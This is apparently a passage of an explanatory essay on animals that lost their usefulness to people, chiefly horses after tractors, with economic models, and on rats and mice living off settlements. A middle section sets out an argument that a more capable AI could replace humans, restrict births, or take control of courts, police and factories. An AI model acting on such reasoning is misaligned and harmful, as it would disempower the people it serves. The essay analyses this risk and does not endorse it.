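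People also disagree about what farmed animals feel when they are not in pain. A broiler may enjoy eating and resting, or it may feel very little. In 2009 Britain's Farm Animal Welfare Council proposed that every farm animal should have at least "a life worth living", judged from the animal's point of view, and that a growing number should have "a good life". That standard counts comfort and pleasure as well as suffering, but people still have to judge all three from the outside.

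Cattle on pasture are the most likely farmed animals to have lives worth living, and caged hens and crated sows are the least likely. Broiler chickens are the most disputed case, and the most important among land animals because most land animals raised and killed for food are broilers. Farmed fish may outnumber all farmed land animals, but researchers know far less about what fish feel in crowded tanks.

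## What happened to horses when engines replaced them

Farmers keep a hen alive while her eggs are worth more than her feed. The history of the horse shows what can happen to a useful species when people find a cheaper way to do its work. It also shows the risk of judging too early, because new transport machines increased the number of horses for most of the nineteenth century.

### Why canals and railways raised the demand for horses

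A horse on a towpath can move about fifty times the load it can pull in a cart, so canals greatly reduced the number of horses needed to move a ton of goods. Railways replaced horses altogether on long routes. At the start of 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, but by 1833, after the railway opened, only one did.

But trains stopped at stations, and horses had to take goods and passengers the rest of the way, as Revs Institute's *Been There, Done That* explains. Moving a ton of goods 100 miles by road takes 100 ton-miles of horse haulage (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile). By rail, it might take only 4, for the trips to and from the stations. Total horse haulage would then rise only if freight grew more than 25-fold. Over the century, cheap transport and a growing economy increased traffic so much that demand for horses rose.

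London had about 11,000 horses in 1800 and 200,000 in 1900, according to The Victorian Web. British railway companies owned 27,826 horses for carting and shunting in 1913, the peak according to *The Fall of the Railway Horse* (2016). The number of working horses in England peaked only in 1901, at 3.25 million, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*. By 1924 it was below two million.

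### The rise and fall in American figures

The best long series comes from the US farm census, in USDA's *Horses and Mules*. The right-hand column gives tractors' share of farm pulling power, as estimated in *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001).

| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Tractors' share of pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 million | None |
| 1870 | 8.3 million | None |
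| 1900 | 21.6 million | Almost none |
| 1920 | 25.2 million | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 88% |
| 1959 | 3.0 million | 97% (1960) |

Published figures for the peak range from about 20 million to more than 27 million, mainly because they cover different animals. Horses alone peaked at 21.4 million on farms in 1915, according to a yearbook entry reprinted in *1938* (2013). This is probably the basis for round figures such as Farmer Mac's "approximately 20 million". Horses and mules together peaked at 26.7 million on farms in 1918, according to the yearly estimates that Olmstead and Rhode use. The census missed that peak because it counted only in 1910 and 1920. Another 3.45 million or so horses lived off farms in 1910, mostly in cities and mines. Adding them to the census's 24.1 million gives the 27.5 million that The Victorian Web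 reports for that year.

Accounts of the decline also disagree about its speed. By the census figures, the number of American horses fell by 60 percent between 1930 and 1950, and by 70 percent between 1920 and 1950. The common claim that 90 percent disappeared between 1930 and 1950 is close to right only for the whole decline. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, which revisits the economist Wassily Leontief's comparison of horses with human workers, puts that decline at nearly 88 percent by 1960.

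The number of horses and mules on US farms fell slowly at first, then faster. In *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, Csorba (1959) found a fall of 44 percent in the twenty years to 1940, 46 percent in the next ten, and 57 percent in the eight after that. The annual rate of decline rose from about 3 percent to 6 percent, and then to 10 percent.

Horse numbers fell sooner in cities than on farms. Olmstead and Rhode cite an estimate that only 380,000 horses remained off farms by 1925, almost 90% fewer than fifteen years earlier. The estimate may overstate the drop, since a Time article from the mid-1920s gave a figure of 1.8 million horses in cities.

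### Why horses and tractors coexisted for decades

The first petrol tractors were huge and could plough but not weed between rows of growing plants. The Farmall of 1924 could weed between rows and also drive the machinery it towed. Rubber tyres, which reached the market in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling. With each improvement, tractors could do another of the horse's tasks, but a farmer who needed a horse for one remaining task still had to feed it all year. In 1940 about 19 percent of American farms had both tractors and horses or mules, 53 percent had only the animals, and fewer than 5 percent had only tractors. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that most farms no longer needed horses by the early 1940s, so those shares made the horse's position look more secure than it was. Southeast AgNet (2026) reports that by 1954 American farms had 4.69 million tractors and about 4.1 million horses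 and mules.

Falling horse and feed prices also delayed the switch to tractors. As northern farmers bought tractors, they sold horses, and the inflation-adjusted price of a grown horse fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925. Feed became cheaper too, because tractors helped farmers grow more and left fewer animals to eat it. Both changes made horses a better bargain for farmers without tractors. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3 percent of farms had a tractor in 1925, but horse prices there had already halved since 1920. Some Californian tractor dealers took horses in part payment and shipped them to the South.

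Breeders reacted much faster than farmers. Olmstead and Rhode calculated the ratio of a mature horse's price to the cost of raising a foal to that age. Breeding loses money when this ratio falls below one. They found that a lasting 10 percent drop in the ratio reduced the number of foals per horse by roughly 7 to 9 percent. In several leading breeding states, the number of registered stallions and jacks (male donkeys, which sire mules) fell by more than two-thirds in the ten years after 1915. By 1931 breeders were producing only about half the foals needed to keep the population steady. The average age of farm horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935.

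The number of living horses was a late sign that engines were replacing them. In 1925 American farms still had 22 million horses and mules, but most new investment in farm power was already going into tractors.

### When a working animal is worth keeping

Keeping a grown horse pays on the same condition as adding a hen to a cage:

marginal product ≥ upkeep cost

A horse's work over a year has to pay for a full year of feed, even if the horse works only 100 days. For breeding to be worthwhile, a new horse's work must also cover the cost of raising it for about three years before it can do a full day's work. This is why the number of foals fell long before farmers got rid of their old horses.

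Horses were expensive to keep mainly because their feed took land. A grown farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. Between 1880 and 1920, farm horses and mules consumed the output of about 22 percent of the cropland Americans harvested, and those in cities and mines took another 5 percent. Farmers also spent 792 million hours caring for horses in 1944, or about 63 hours per animal.

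Clark writes that there was always a wage at which every horse could have stayed employed, but "that wage was so low that it did not pay for their feed."

### Why comparative advantage did not save the horse

A party has a comparative advantage in a task when it gives up less than another party by doing that task instead of something else. In other words, it has the lower opportunity cost, even if the other party is better at every task. Economists often use this idea, which also applied to horses, to argue that less productive workers will always have something useful to do.

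Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles in a day, while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing, because ploughing an acre with the horse means giving up 5 ton-miles of hauling, while ploughing it with the tractor means giving up 10.

Now suppose a farmer has one tractor, 3 acres to plough each day, and neighbours who will pay for any hauling he can do. Without a horse, the tractor ploughs for three-fifths of the day and hauls 20 ton-miles in the time left. If a horse ploughs one of the acres, the tractor ploughs for only two-fifths of the day and can haul 30 ton-miles. The horse's marginal product is the extra 10 ton-miles, twice what it could haul itself.

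If hauling earns 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse adds $1 a day. Its upkeep is 60 cents a day, so it is worth keeping. If the price of hauling drops to 5 cents, the horse adds only 50 cents, and the farmer loses 10 cents a day by keeping it. The horse still has the comparative advantage in ploughing, because the lower price doesn't change the opportunity costs, which are still 5 and 10 ton-miles.

That value falls as machines become cheaper. A tractor that costs $5 a day to own and run, and hauls 50 ton-miles a day, breaks even at 10 cents per ton-mile. If its daily cost falls to $2.50, competition between tractor owners will push the price of hauling towards 5 cents. The same tractor can then plough an acre for 50 cents, so nobody has a reason to pay more than that for a horse to plough it. As long as people can keep buying more tractors, a horse's daily work is worth at most a fifth of a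 tractor's daily cost. If the horse's upkeep costs more than that, its owner will get rid of it.

The classic argument for comparative advantage is about trade between countries. The people of a poor country have to eat whether or not they trade, so their upkeep is not a cost of trading with them, and trade can make both sides better off. But a horse's owner could avoid the cost of its upkeep by not keeping it.

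Upkeep costs fell as feed got cheaper, but not by enough to save the horse. The economist Brad DeLong discusses why in Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015). Economists often argue that new technology lowers prices, leaves people with more to spend, and so creates demand for the workers it displaced. DeLong replies that one could have said the same of horses and their oats, yet "at the margin the horse was not worth its feed and care." Upkeep could fall only so far because land and labour had other uses. Farmers could graze dairy cows and beef cattle on the horses' pasture, and use the time spent grooming horses for paid work. The cropland that fed American horses and mules shrank from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960.

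### What became of the displaced horses

Much of the fall of over 20 million horses happened because horses died of old age and breeders did not replace them. Olmstead and Rhode report that many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor, partly out of attachment. In 1940 federally inspected plants slaughtered about 19,000 horses and mules, equal to 6 percent of the 314,000 that "disappeared" from farms that year.

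Slaughter became much more common after the Second World War. In Csorba's yearly figures, it peaked at about 357,000 animals in 1952, and its share of disappearances reached 49 percent in 1956. Most of the meat went into dog and cat food. From 1940 to 1958, the plants slaughtered about 3.4 million horses and mules, while the number on farms fell by 11.4 million.

These percentages are imprecise. Csorba's "disappeared" column is the yearly drop in the farm population, so it leaves out animals that died but were replaced by foals. Including them would lower the slaughter shares. But the slaughter column covers only federally inspected plants, so it leaves out animals that went to smaller slaughterhouses, and including those would raise the shares. Still, the increase after the war is too large to be explained by the method. It suggests that owners' attachment protected many old horses while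 their meat was worth little, and fewer once pet-food makers wanted it.

British horses seem to have fared worse. The animal charity Blue Cross reported in 1952 that 719,500 farm horses had gone to slaughter since 1939, according to Jane Badger Books' *The Saving of the Railway Horse*. The charity estimated that the total number of horses fell by 1.5 million in about the same period, so slaughtered farm horses made up nearly half of the decline. Meat was rationed in Britain at the time.

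Some of the remaining horses did very little work. In 1956, about 15 percent of the horses and mules on American farms did no farm work or were only ridden. Two-thirds of the farms that still worked their animals did so on fewer than ten days in the year. Many of these farms were small and had no tractor, so not all the owners were keeping horses for pleasure.

People later kept horses mainly for pleasure. A government survey counted 5.3 million horses and other equines in the United States in 1999, almost all of them kept for recreation. That was about a fifth of the 1910 total, though later industry estimates have been somewhat higher. The historian Matthew Lowenstein argues in a Hoover Institution interview that people are fond of horses, but not fond enough to keep giving up so much land to feed them. The decline since 1910 supports his argument, but the 1999 count also shows that affection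 can keep millions of animals alive after their work has gone, if people enjoy the species.

### Other animals and crops that lost their use

Mules had no such second use. They are the offspring of a male donkey and a mare, are almost always sterile, and were bred almost entirely for work. *6 Million Mules* (Klinkenborg, 2017) reports that the number of mules in the United States peaked at nearly 6 million in 1925 and was 28,000 in 2007. The 2007 figure may be too low, because that year's farm census counted roughly 280,000 mules, donkeys and burros together. Even if all of those had been mules, the number would have fallen by about 95 percent.

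Working oxen declined earlier, as horses took over much of their work. Collins estimates that the number of oxen in England fell by at least three-quarters between 1800 and 1850, although farmers in parts of the south and east started using them again. Cattle as a species hardly suffered, since people still wanted beef and milk. In Britain and the United States, few people ate horses by choice, so they had much less reason to keep horses that were not needed for pulling.

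Donkeys remain numerous because many of the people who use them still can't afford engines. The world has around 50 million donkeys, more than in the 1960s, and Ethiopia has the most. China's donkeys fell from about 11 million around 1990 to roughly 2 million in recent years, as farmers mechanized and manufacturers bought donkey skins to make ejiao, a gelatin used in traditional medicine. Chinese buyers then turned to Africa, where the skin trade killed so many working donkeys that the African Union agreed in 2024 to ban it. A new use for an animal can therefore also endanger it, if people can earn more by slaughtering the animal than by keeping it.

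The Syrian wild ass survived for about four thousand years after people stopped using it. Bennett and colleagues showed from ancient DNA in 2022 that the kunga, a prized draught animal of Bronze Age Syria and Mesopotamia, was a cross between a female donkey and a male Syrian wild ass. Kungas pulled the wagons of kings, but people stopped breeding them after domestic horses arrived. The wild ass went on living in the desert without human care. It died out in the late 1920s, after hunters acquired modern rifles and motor vehicles. Its independence did not protect it once people could hunt it so easily.

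Breeds can disappear even while their species thrives. Countries have reported about 8,800 livestock breeds to the UN's FAO, and around 600 of them, or 7 percent, are extinct. In FAO's recent assessments, somewhat more than a quarter of the surviving local breeds are at risk, but the status of over half is unknown, so the true share could be much higher. The Lincolnshire Curly Coat, an English pig that farmers valued for its fat, died out around 1972 after customers came to prefer lean meat. The Suffolk Punch, a heavy farm horse, nearly died out too, with only nine foals registered in 1966. Yet pigs were still plentiful in 1972, and riding horses were about to become more popular. Demand for a species protects the breeds that best meet it, and those breeds can replace the others.

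Crops can lose even more, because many cannot sow themselves. Before maize became the staple of eastern North America about a thousand years ago, people there grew several native plants for their seeds, including sumpweed, a relative of the sunflower. Over many generations, cultivation made its seeds several times larger than those of wild plants. Farmers gradually gave it up for maize, and the large-seeded form is now extinct. Archaeologists know it only from old seeds in caves and hearths, while wild sumpweed still grows across much of the region.

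## Whether humans could stay useful to a more capable AI

Some writers expect that humans could earn a living by trading with a far more capable AI, because people who lose their work can offer to do something else, unlike horses replaced by tractors. Others often reply that people don't trade with ants.

### Why people don't trade with ants

In *We don't trade with ants* (2023), Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues that ants could do useful work for humans, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, carrying glue into cracks or keeping other insects off crops, and that humans can't force them to do much of this work. She therefore thinks most people are broadly wrong to assume that humans don't trade with ants because ants have nothing to offer or because humans can take whatever ants have.

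Ants would also be cheap to hire. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a colony of a million needs about 2 kg, or around $3 worth of sugar. Grace allows $5 a day, to tempt the ants away from foraging. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. Meat ants take weeks to strip a carcass. If they take three weeks to strip a 1.5 kg animal, they move about 70 grams a day, and Grace guesses that the floor of a small cafeteria collects less than that in crumbs.

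Grace concludes that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. People can't tell ants which floor to clean or promise them sugar for cleaning it, and an ant may not remember a bargain five minutes later. Even a simple message would help both sides. If ants understood that leaving a house at once would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, people would not have to poison them. Humans and AI systems can already talk to each other, so they would not face this obstacle.

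The essayist Gwern Branwen replied that humans communicate with dogs and horses but still don't trade with them. People own these animals and decide which ones breed. A dog that stars in films may earn millions for her trainer and receive biscuits in return. If an animal won't do what people want, people breed descendants that will, as they did with wolves, or switch to another species, as they did when they replaced the kunga with horses. Gwern blames that switch for the extinction of the kunga's wild parent species, but the extinction came thousands of years later.

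In a trade, either side can refuse and keep what it already has. Giving a dog a treat for a trick isn't a trade in this sense, because although she can refuse to sit, she can't take the fee for her film work and find another owner.

A shared language also does not guarantee trade. Enslaved people could negotiate as well as anyone, but their owners took their work by force. Language made this easier, because a threat works only on someone who understands it. European colonists and Native Americans traded furs and deerskins for generations, and Massachusetts for a time accepted shell beads called wampum as legal money, but colonists still took most of the land.

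Communication makes trade possible, but the weaker party also needs the power to refuse and something worth buying. Grace herself doubts whether humans would keep having something worth buying. Ants can do things that people can't, but an AI may eventually do everything that people can, and she accepts that humans would then be less useful to it than talking ants would be to people. But an AI could become very powerful well before it could do every human task, so she thinks humans might keep some niche uses for a while.

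### The replacement argument

Gwern's point about breeding leads to a more general argument:

1. A dominant party keeps a weaker one only for its services.
2. The dominant party can make or breed something that provides the same services with fewer resources.
3. The resources it would save are worth more to it than the cost of making the change.
4. Nothing else, such as law or affection, holds it back.

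Therefore it will replace the weaker party.

Premise 2 can be true even if each person does better work than each machine. Suppose an AI has a limited supply of power, which it can use either to feed people or to run machines. A person needs about 100 watts, which an ordinary diet supplies, and does work worth $10 a day to the AI. A machine needs 10 watts and does work worth $5 a day. The person is twice as productive, but 100 watts would run ten machines, which would do work worth $50 a day. Keeping the person costs the AI $40 a day. If building the machines and switching to them costs $4,000, the change pays for itself in 100 days.

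The person's work must be worth at least their upkeep, as a horse's had to be. The person's true upkeep is the $50 a day that the AI gives up by not running machines on the same power.

Premise 3 would be false while an AI relied on people to run its power stations and build its chips, because it would lose far more than it gained by replacing them too early. People can also fight back, so an AI might lose less by bargaining with them than by fighting them. If mosquitoes could agree to stop biting, people might likewise do better to supply them with stored blood than to try to wipe them out. But an AI would have to keep up its side of a bargain every year and would have to remove people only once, so a patient AI might prefer removal even if that took a lot of resources.

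Replacement can happen without killing. Much of the fall in American horse numbers came from breeders producing fewer foals. But people decide for themselves whether to have children, so an AI could not reduce their numbers just by no longer breeding them. It would have to restrict births or leave people too little to live on.

### From horses to workers

The economist Wassily Leontief was comparing workers with horses by 1966, according to *Learning more from horse employment history*. He returned to the comparison in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983). Leontief wrote that the role of humans as the most important factor of production was bound to diminish, as the role of horses had. The best-known line attributed to him, that humans could go the way of horses, is a later paraphrase, as Edwards (2026) explains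 in *‘Humans could go the way of horses’*.

His argument, as reprinted by the website Fabius Maximus (2015), begins with why earlier machines did not make workers obsolete. Steam engines replaced muscle but needed people to guide them, so demand for mental work rose, and wages rose with it. Computers can replace the mental work too. Workers can delay being replaced by accepting lower pay, just as farmers could have delayed the switch to tractors by giving their horses fewer oats. But machines keep improving, while a worker or a horse needs a minimum to live on. Brad DeLong similarly writes in *What would “peak human” look like?* that every machine since the potter's wheel has needed something to control it, and that until recently the human brain had no serious rival for that job.

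Leontief was wrong about the timing. American unemployment passed 10 percent in 1982 but has generally stayed far below that since, and median real wages have not fallen as he feared. Most economists now dismiss his comparison of workers to horses. However, people who predicted that railways would make horses unnecessary were also wrong for most of a century.

*The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* (DeLong, 2026) quotes an article in which the journalist Annie Lowrey tells workers to ask themselves whether they are coal or a horse. More efficient steam engines increased the demand for coal, whereas engines eventually made most horses unnecessary. The question is hard to answer in advance, because for most of the nineteenth century engines seemed to be increasing the demand for horses too.

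The historian Matthew Lowenstein applies the case directly to AI in his interview with the Hoover Institution. He argues that it takes a lot of resources to keep something that is no longer useful and not valued for its own sake. An AI with goals of its own would therefore have strong incentives to use the resources people need, even if it were not hostile to them. Lowenstein does not think that comparative advantage or rivalry between several AIs would protect people.

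Competing employers bid up a worker's wage when the work is worth more than it costs. But if a horse's work is worth less than its feed, no farmer will take it, however many are competing. Rival AIs might still want people as allies, but only while people had something to contribute. Lowenstein concludes that people should consider dramatically slowing or halting the development of advanced AI. His argument applies only to an AI that places little value on people themselves.

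In his essay *Horses* (December 2025), Andy Jones, an early researcher at the AI company Anthropic, points out that engines improved steadily for two centuries but overtook horses suddenly. He found the same pattern in chess, where programs gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. A 380-point lead gives a player an expected score of about 90 percent, which leaves the opponent with about 10 percent. At 50 points a year, a grandmaster's expected score against the programs falls from 90 percent to 10 percent in about 15 years.

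Jones's own work changed faster. He and other long-serving staff used to answer about 4,000 questions a month from new colleagues. Six months after Anthropic's AI, Claude, became good enough to help, he was getting 80 percent fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month. If his colleagues saw the same drop, people were then answering fewer than 3 percent of all the questions. Making answers easier to get had greatly increased demand for them, as railways did for haulage, but Claude did almost all of the extra work. Jones points out that answering questions was only part of his job.

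### Why people may be harder to replace than horses

In *What About The Horses?*, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) gives several reasons to expect a better outcome for people than for horses. He argues that horses and engines were almost perfect substitutes, while humans and AIs are not. Two kinds of worker are perfect substitutes if one can replace the other at the same rate in every task. To be a perfect substitute for humans, an AI that does the work of ten programmers would also have to do the work of ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. Even workers with and without a degree are far from perfect substitutes for each other. If one group's wage rises by 1 percent relative to the other's, employers reduce that group's relative numbers by a little under 2 percent, whereas with perfect substitutes they would switch entirely to the other group.

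If AIs are much better than people at some tasks and only slightly better at others, an extra person can free AIs for the work they do best. Unlike horses, people can also use new technology. Farmers still make a living although food has become much cheaper, because machines such as tractors let each of them produce far more.

But horses were not perfect substitutes for engines either. A horse can find its own way home, feed itself on grass, recover from injuries and produce more horses. These differences delayed the replacement of horses but did not prevent it. AIs are also much easier to multiply than people. One critic of Tabarrok estimated that raising a new worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while starting another copy of an AI takes about 20 minutes. Even where people keep a small advantage, their employer may find it cheaper to add more AIs.

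Splitting a job between people and AIs also has a cost. In *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a series of steps and find that the logic of comparative advantage can fail when AI performs several steps in a row. Suppose an AI can do three steps for $1, $4 and $1, and a person can do the middle one for $3. Using the person saves $1 on that step but adds two handovers, one in each direction. If each handover costs $1, the total rises from $6 to $7, so the firm will leave all three steps to the AI even though the person is cheaper at one of them.

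In *You are not a horse* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht looks at what customers buy rather than which tasks AI can do. He takes "humans become horses" to mean that demand for human labour falls to zero. For that to happen, nobody could spend a dollar on anything a person had helped design, make, deliver or sell. When AI makes one product cheaper, customers spend the money they save on something else. As manufactured goods became cheaper in the twentieth century, Americans spent more of their income on services, where a larger share of the value goes to workers.

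Albrecht expects this shift to continue because it depends more on rising incomes than on prices. He cites research that attributes more than three-quarters of past shifts of this kind to income. In an experiment he describes, people valued human-made art 44 percent more when others could not have it, but AI-generated art only 21 percent more.

He then estimates how small labour's share of the economy could become. Suppose AI takes over 85 percent of the economy, and human labour makes up at least 30 percent of the value of everything else:

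labour's share ≥ 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, or 4.5 percent

Albrecht calls this the lowest possible bound, but it depends entirely on the 15 and 30 percent he assumes. The economist Philip Trammell argues that AI will keep inventing new products that compete with human-made ones. Albrecht cites Trammell's example of original Coca-Cola, which once had half of the soda market but fell below a fifth as other drinks multiplied. Labour now receives very roughly 60 percent of American income. If its share fell to 4.5 percent, the economy would have to grow about 13-fold to keep total pay where it is. Albrecht's argument requires that much growth, and an economy run largely by AI might achieve it.

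Albrecht's definition of going the way of horses also sets the wrong threshold, because it requires demand to fall to zero. Demand for horses themselves never fell that far, since Americans went on keeping millions of them for recreation. Most of the jobs horses kept, such as racing and pony rides, require a horse. People might similarly keep the jobs in which customers specifically want a human, but these might support only a fraction of the people alive today.

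Labour data from 2026 do not settle the question. Edwards reports that in January, Goldman Sachs analysts estimated that AI could automate 25 percent of American work hours. They expected it to displace only 6 to 7 percent of jobs over the full adoption period, and to raise unemployment by about 0.6 percentage points at its peak. But they based the job-loss estimate on the historical relation between productivity and displacement, which the horse comparison suggests could break down. The evidence from software is also mixed. Albrecht cites an experiment in which programmers finished a task 55.8 percent faster with an AI assistant, but also an official projection that the number of American software developers will grow by 17.9 percent between 2024 and 2034. In an essay discussed by Willison (2026), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI has not replaced software engineers and won't.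 Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* warns that lasting effects may take years to appear in the data, and that findings about today's systems can quickly become obsolete.

### When wages fall below the cost of living

People could have jobs available and still not earn enough to live on. Tabarrok concedes that working beside AIs could increase a person's output but lower the price of that output by even more. That would reduce wages, possibly below subsistence. DeLong's question about the horse, whether it is worth its food and care, would then apply to the last person hired.

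One reason to hope otherwise is that AI would also make food and housing cheaper. It could reduce the cost of living much more broadly than tractors reduced the cost of keeping a horse. But most workers also need equipment, and its owners can choose to invest in machines that don't need a worker. The discussion of *Learning more from horse employment history* includes a simple model of this choice. In one version, an economy produces a single good in two ways:

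output = A × (people's equipment)^⅓ × labour^⅔ + B × (automated equipment)

A measures how productive people are with their equipment, and B measures how productive fully automated equipment is. Owners move equipment to wherever it earns more. If labour is constant and both kinds of production continue, wages change at this approximate rate:

wage growth = 1.5 × growth of A − 0.5 × growth of B

If A grows by 1.5 percent a year and B by 10 percent, wages fall by 2.75 percent a year and halve in about 25 years. They fall because owners move equipment from people's workplaces to automated ones, not because people become less skilled. To keep wages steady, A would have to grow by about 3.3 percent a year. Governments or companies might achieve that by favouring technology that helps people work over technology that replaces them.

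The model measures wages in the good itself, so a fall in the good's price can't make up for a fall in wages. But the model has only one good to buy, so it leaves out Albrecht's main point, that people could shift their spending towards human services. The two sides disagree largely about whether that shift would outweigh the movement of equipment away from workers.

### Whether humans or an AI govern the economy

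Tabarrok also argues that humans own the AIs, so they will receive the income that AIs generate and can spend it on things other people make. In an article that DeLong (2015) excerpts in *Must-Read*, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee similarly argue that people, unlike horses, can own capital and vote for policies that protect them.

Leontief thought horses would have fared very differently if they could vote. He joked that if they could have joined a political party, Congress might have put 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture and charged the cost to the military budget. For people, he proposed shorter working hours and income from outside the labour market, of the kind social security already provides.

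If humans govern the economy, people do not have to be useful to survive. Children and pensioners already live partly or wholly on what others produce. The danger is that ownership is very unequal, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee acknowledge. DeLong asks what would happen to people who own no property if their work no longer earned them enough to live on. They would depend on voters and governments to share the income from the machines.

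None of these protections would be secure if an AI governed the economy. Owners can collect a company's profits only if courts and police enforce their claim. If an AI controlled the courts, the police and the factories, it could decide whether to honour shares and pensions. It could also repeal the laws that reserve some decisions in surgery or aviation for humans, which Albrecht gives as one reason people will keep some jobs. Even a preference for human-made goods would help workers only if the people with that preference still had money to spend, or if the AI shared it.

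Comparative advantage does not fill this gap. It shows that two parties can both gain by trading instead of leaving each other alone, but it doesn't rule out the stronger one gaining more by taking what the weaker one has. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of superintelligent AI, made this objection when writing about whether such an AI would spare humans some sunlight.

Control could pass from humans to AIs without a coup. Owners might let AIs run their companies because companies run by AIs earned more. Eventually, humans might still legally own everything but be unable to overrule the AIs without ruining the businesses.

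The branch of premise 3 in which a more capable AI could find humans useful is therefore most plausible while AI still needs people to keep it running. People would also have the most bargaining power then. Lasting protection would have to be in place before AI stopped needing people, and it would have to hold even if AI no longer had any use for them.

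## Rats, mice, pigeons and sparrows: living off humans without serving them

Rats and house mice have lived off people for thousands of years without doing any work for them, so machines could not replace them as engines replaced horses. They fit poorly with premise 2 (that species increased because humans found them useful, tolerated them or liked them), since people mostly try to get rid of them.

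### What a settlement offers

A grain store or a row of restaurant bins holds more food than the same area of almost any wild habitat, and people refill it all year. Buildings provide warmth and dry places to nest. Many predators keep away from city centres, and cats do not fully replace them. *Increasing rat numbers in cities are linked to climate warming* (Richardson, McCoy and colleagues, 2025) cites an urban study in which feral cats preyed on less than 1 percent of the rats.

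Few wild species can take advantage of all this. Eating almost anything helps, because what people throw away changes from day to day. So does breeding fast enough to replace the animals that people kill. Rats can have up to 12 litters a year, according to CBS News' *Chicago rat birth control pilot program now in Albany Park*, though wild ones usually have far fewer. The animal also has to tolerate noise, light and occasionally losing its nest. Foxes eat almost anything but breed only once a year, and rabbits breed fast but eat only plants, so neither becomes as numerous in city centres as rats.

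Animals that live off people can come to depend on them. In Canada, brown rats cannot survive in natural areas or get through the winter in cultivated fields, according to the Government of Alberta's *History of rat control in Alberta*.

### House mice and the first villages

House mice moved in with people about 15,000 years ago, some 3,000 years before farming began. *Origins of house mice in ecological niches created by settled hunter-gatherers* (Weissbrod, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) bases this date on mouse teeth from prehistoric sites in the Levant. The sample was 372 teeth from five sites, according to Science News' *How the house mouse tamed itself*. House mouse molars differ slightly in outline from those of a wild relative, *Mus macedonicus*, so the team could tell which species was more common in each period.

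At Ain Mallaha, a hunter-gatherer village in the Jordan Valley, house mice pushed out most of the wild mice when people stayed in one place for long periods. When drought or food shortages made people move more often, the wild mice recovered, according to *Mouse in the house tells tale of human settlement* (Washington University in St. Louis).

Teeth can't show why the balance changed, so for a living comparison Weissbrod trapped 192 spiny mice of two species around the settlements of Maasai herders in Kenya, who move with the seasons. One species made up 87 percent of the mice at the settlements but 45 percent elsewhere. Spiny mice aren't house mice, and the Maasai keep cattle, so this is weak evidence about the Levant in particular. But it shows that people who are only partly settled can shift the balance between two similar species. Weissbrod suggests that house mice had a more flexible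 diet and less fear of people.

He told Gizmodo that these early mice were commensals in the strict sense. They became pests only when people began to farm. A mouse in a grain store lives much like one in a hunter's hut, but the farmer has more to lose.

The mice then travelled with people. *Tracking the Near Eastern origins and European dispersal*, a study of 829 mouse specimens, infers that house mice reached Cyprus as stowaways by 10,800 years ago. They established themselves in eastern Europe only about 6,500 years ago and in southern Europe only about 4,000 years ago, when early towns and exchange networks developed there. By 6,500 years ago, farmers had lived in southeastern Europe for about two thousand years, so scattered farming villages were apparently not enough for the mice to establish themselves.

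### Black rats and the Roman grain trade

Black rats began living with people several times, in widely separated regions, according to *Multiple Geographic Origins of Commensalism and Complex Dispersal History of Black Rats*. This suggests that the species already had suitable traits and moved in with people wherever it could.

The history of black rats in Europe shows how much their numbers depended on human trade. Yu, Jamieson and colleagues (2022), in *Palaeogenomic analysis of black rat (Rattus rattus) reveals multiple European introductions*, sequenced the genomes of 36 rats that lived between the first and seventeenth centuries. In temperate Europe, Roman-era rats form one genetic group and medieval rats another. The first group spread north with the Roman Empire. Rat bones then became scarce, especially between the sixth and eighth centuries, and a second population arrived as trade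 revived. Medieval rats had about 8 percent ancestry from Roman-era rats in western Europe, so some of the earlier population must have survived somewhere.

The researchers could not tell whether the rats declined because large grain shipments stopped, plague killed them, or the climate cooled. Grain weevils disappeared from the northern provinces and came back in much the same way. Weevils don't catch plague, so their similar decline favours the loss of the grain trade as an explanation, though colder weather could have harmed both species.

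Black rats declined again from the eighteenth century, even though people were producing plenty of waste. Brown rats probably outcompeted them for it.

### Rat numbers in sixteen cities

Almost no city counts its rats, so Richardson and colleagues used residents' complaints and inspection records. They found 7 to 17 years of usable data for each of 16 cities, 13 in the United States plus Toronto, Amsterdam and Tokyo. Rat reports rose significantly in 11 cities, most strongly in Washington, San Francisco, Toronto, New York and Amsterdam. They fell in Tokyo, Louisville and New Orleans, and showed no clear trend in Dallas and St Louis.

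The team then compared the trends with five characteristics of the cities, which together explained 66 percent of the variation.

| Characteristic | Share of the explained variation |
|---|---|
| Warming above the long-term average | 40.7% |
| Vegetation cover (less vegetation, more rats) | 34.3% |
| Human population density | 19.4% |
| Economic output | 3.4% |
| Minimum temperature | 2.3% |

Complaints can rise because reporting becomes easier, but the team excluded cities that had changed their reporting systems, and studies in several cities have found that complaints track the number of rats trapped. The ranking of causes is less certain, because sixteen cities are very few for comparing five causes, and one or two unusual cities could change the order. If warming helps rats by making winters milder, reports should have risen most in winter or in the coldest cities, but neither happened.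 The link with dense, built-up areas is easier to explain, because more people and less green space mean more waste and more places to nest.

### Pigeons and sparrows

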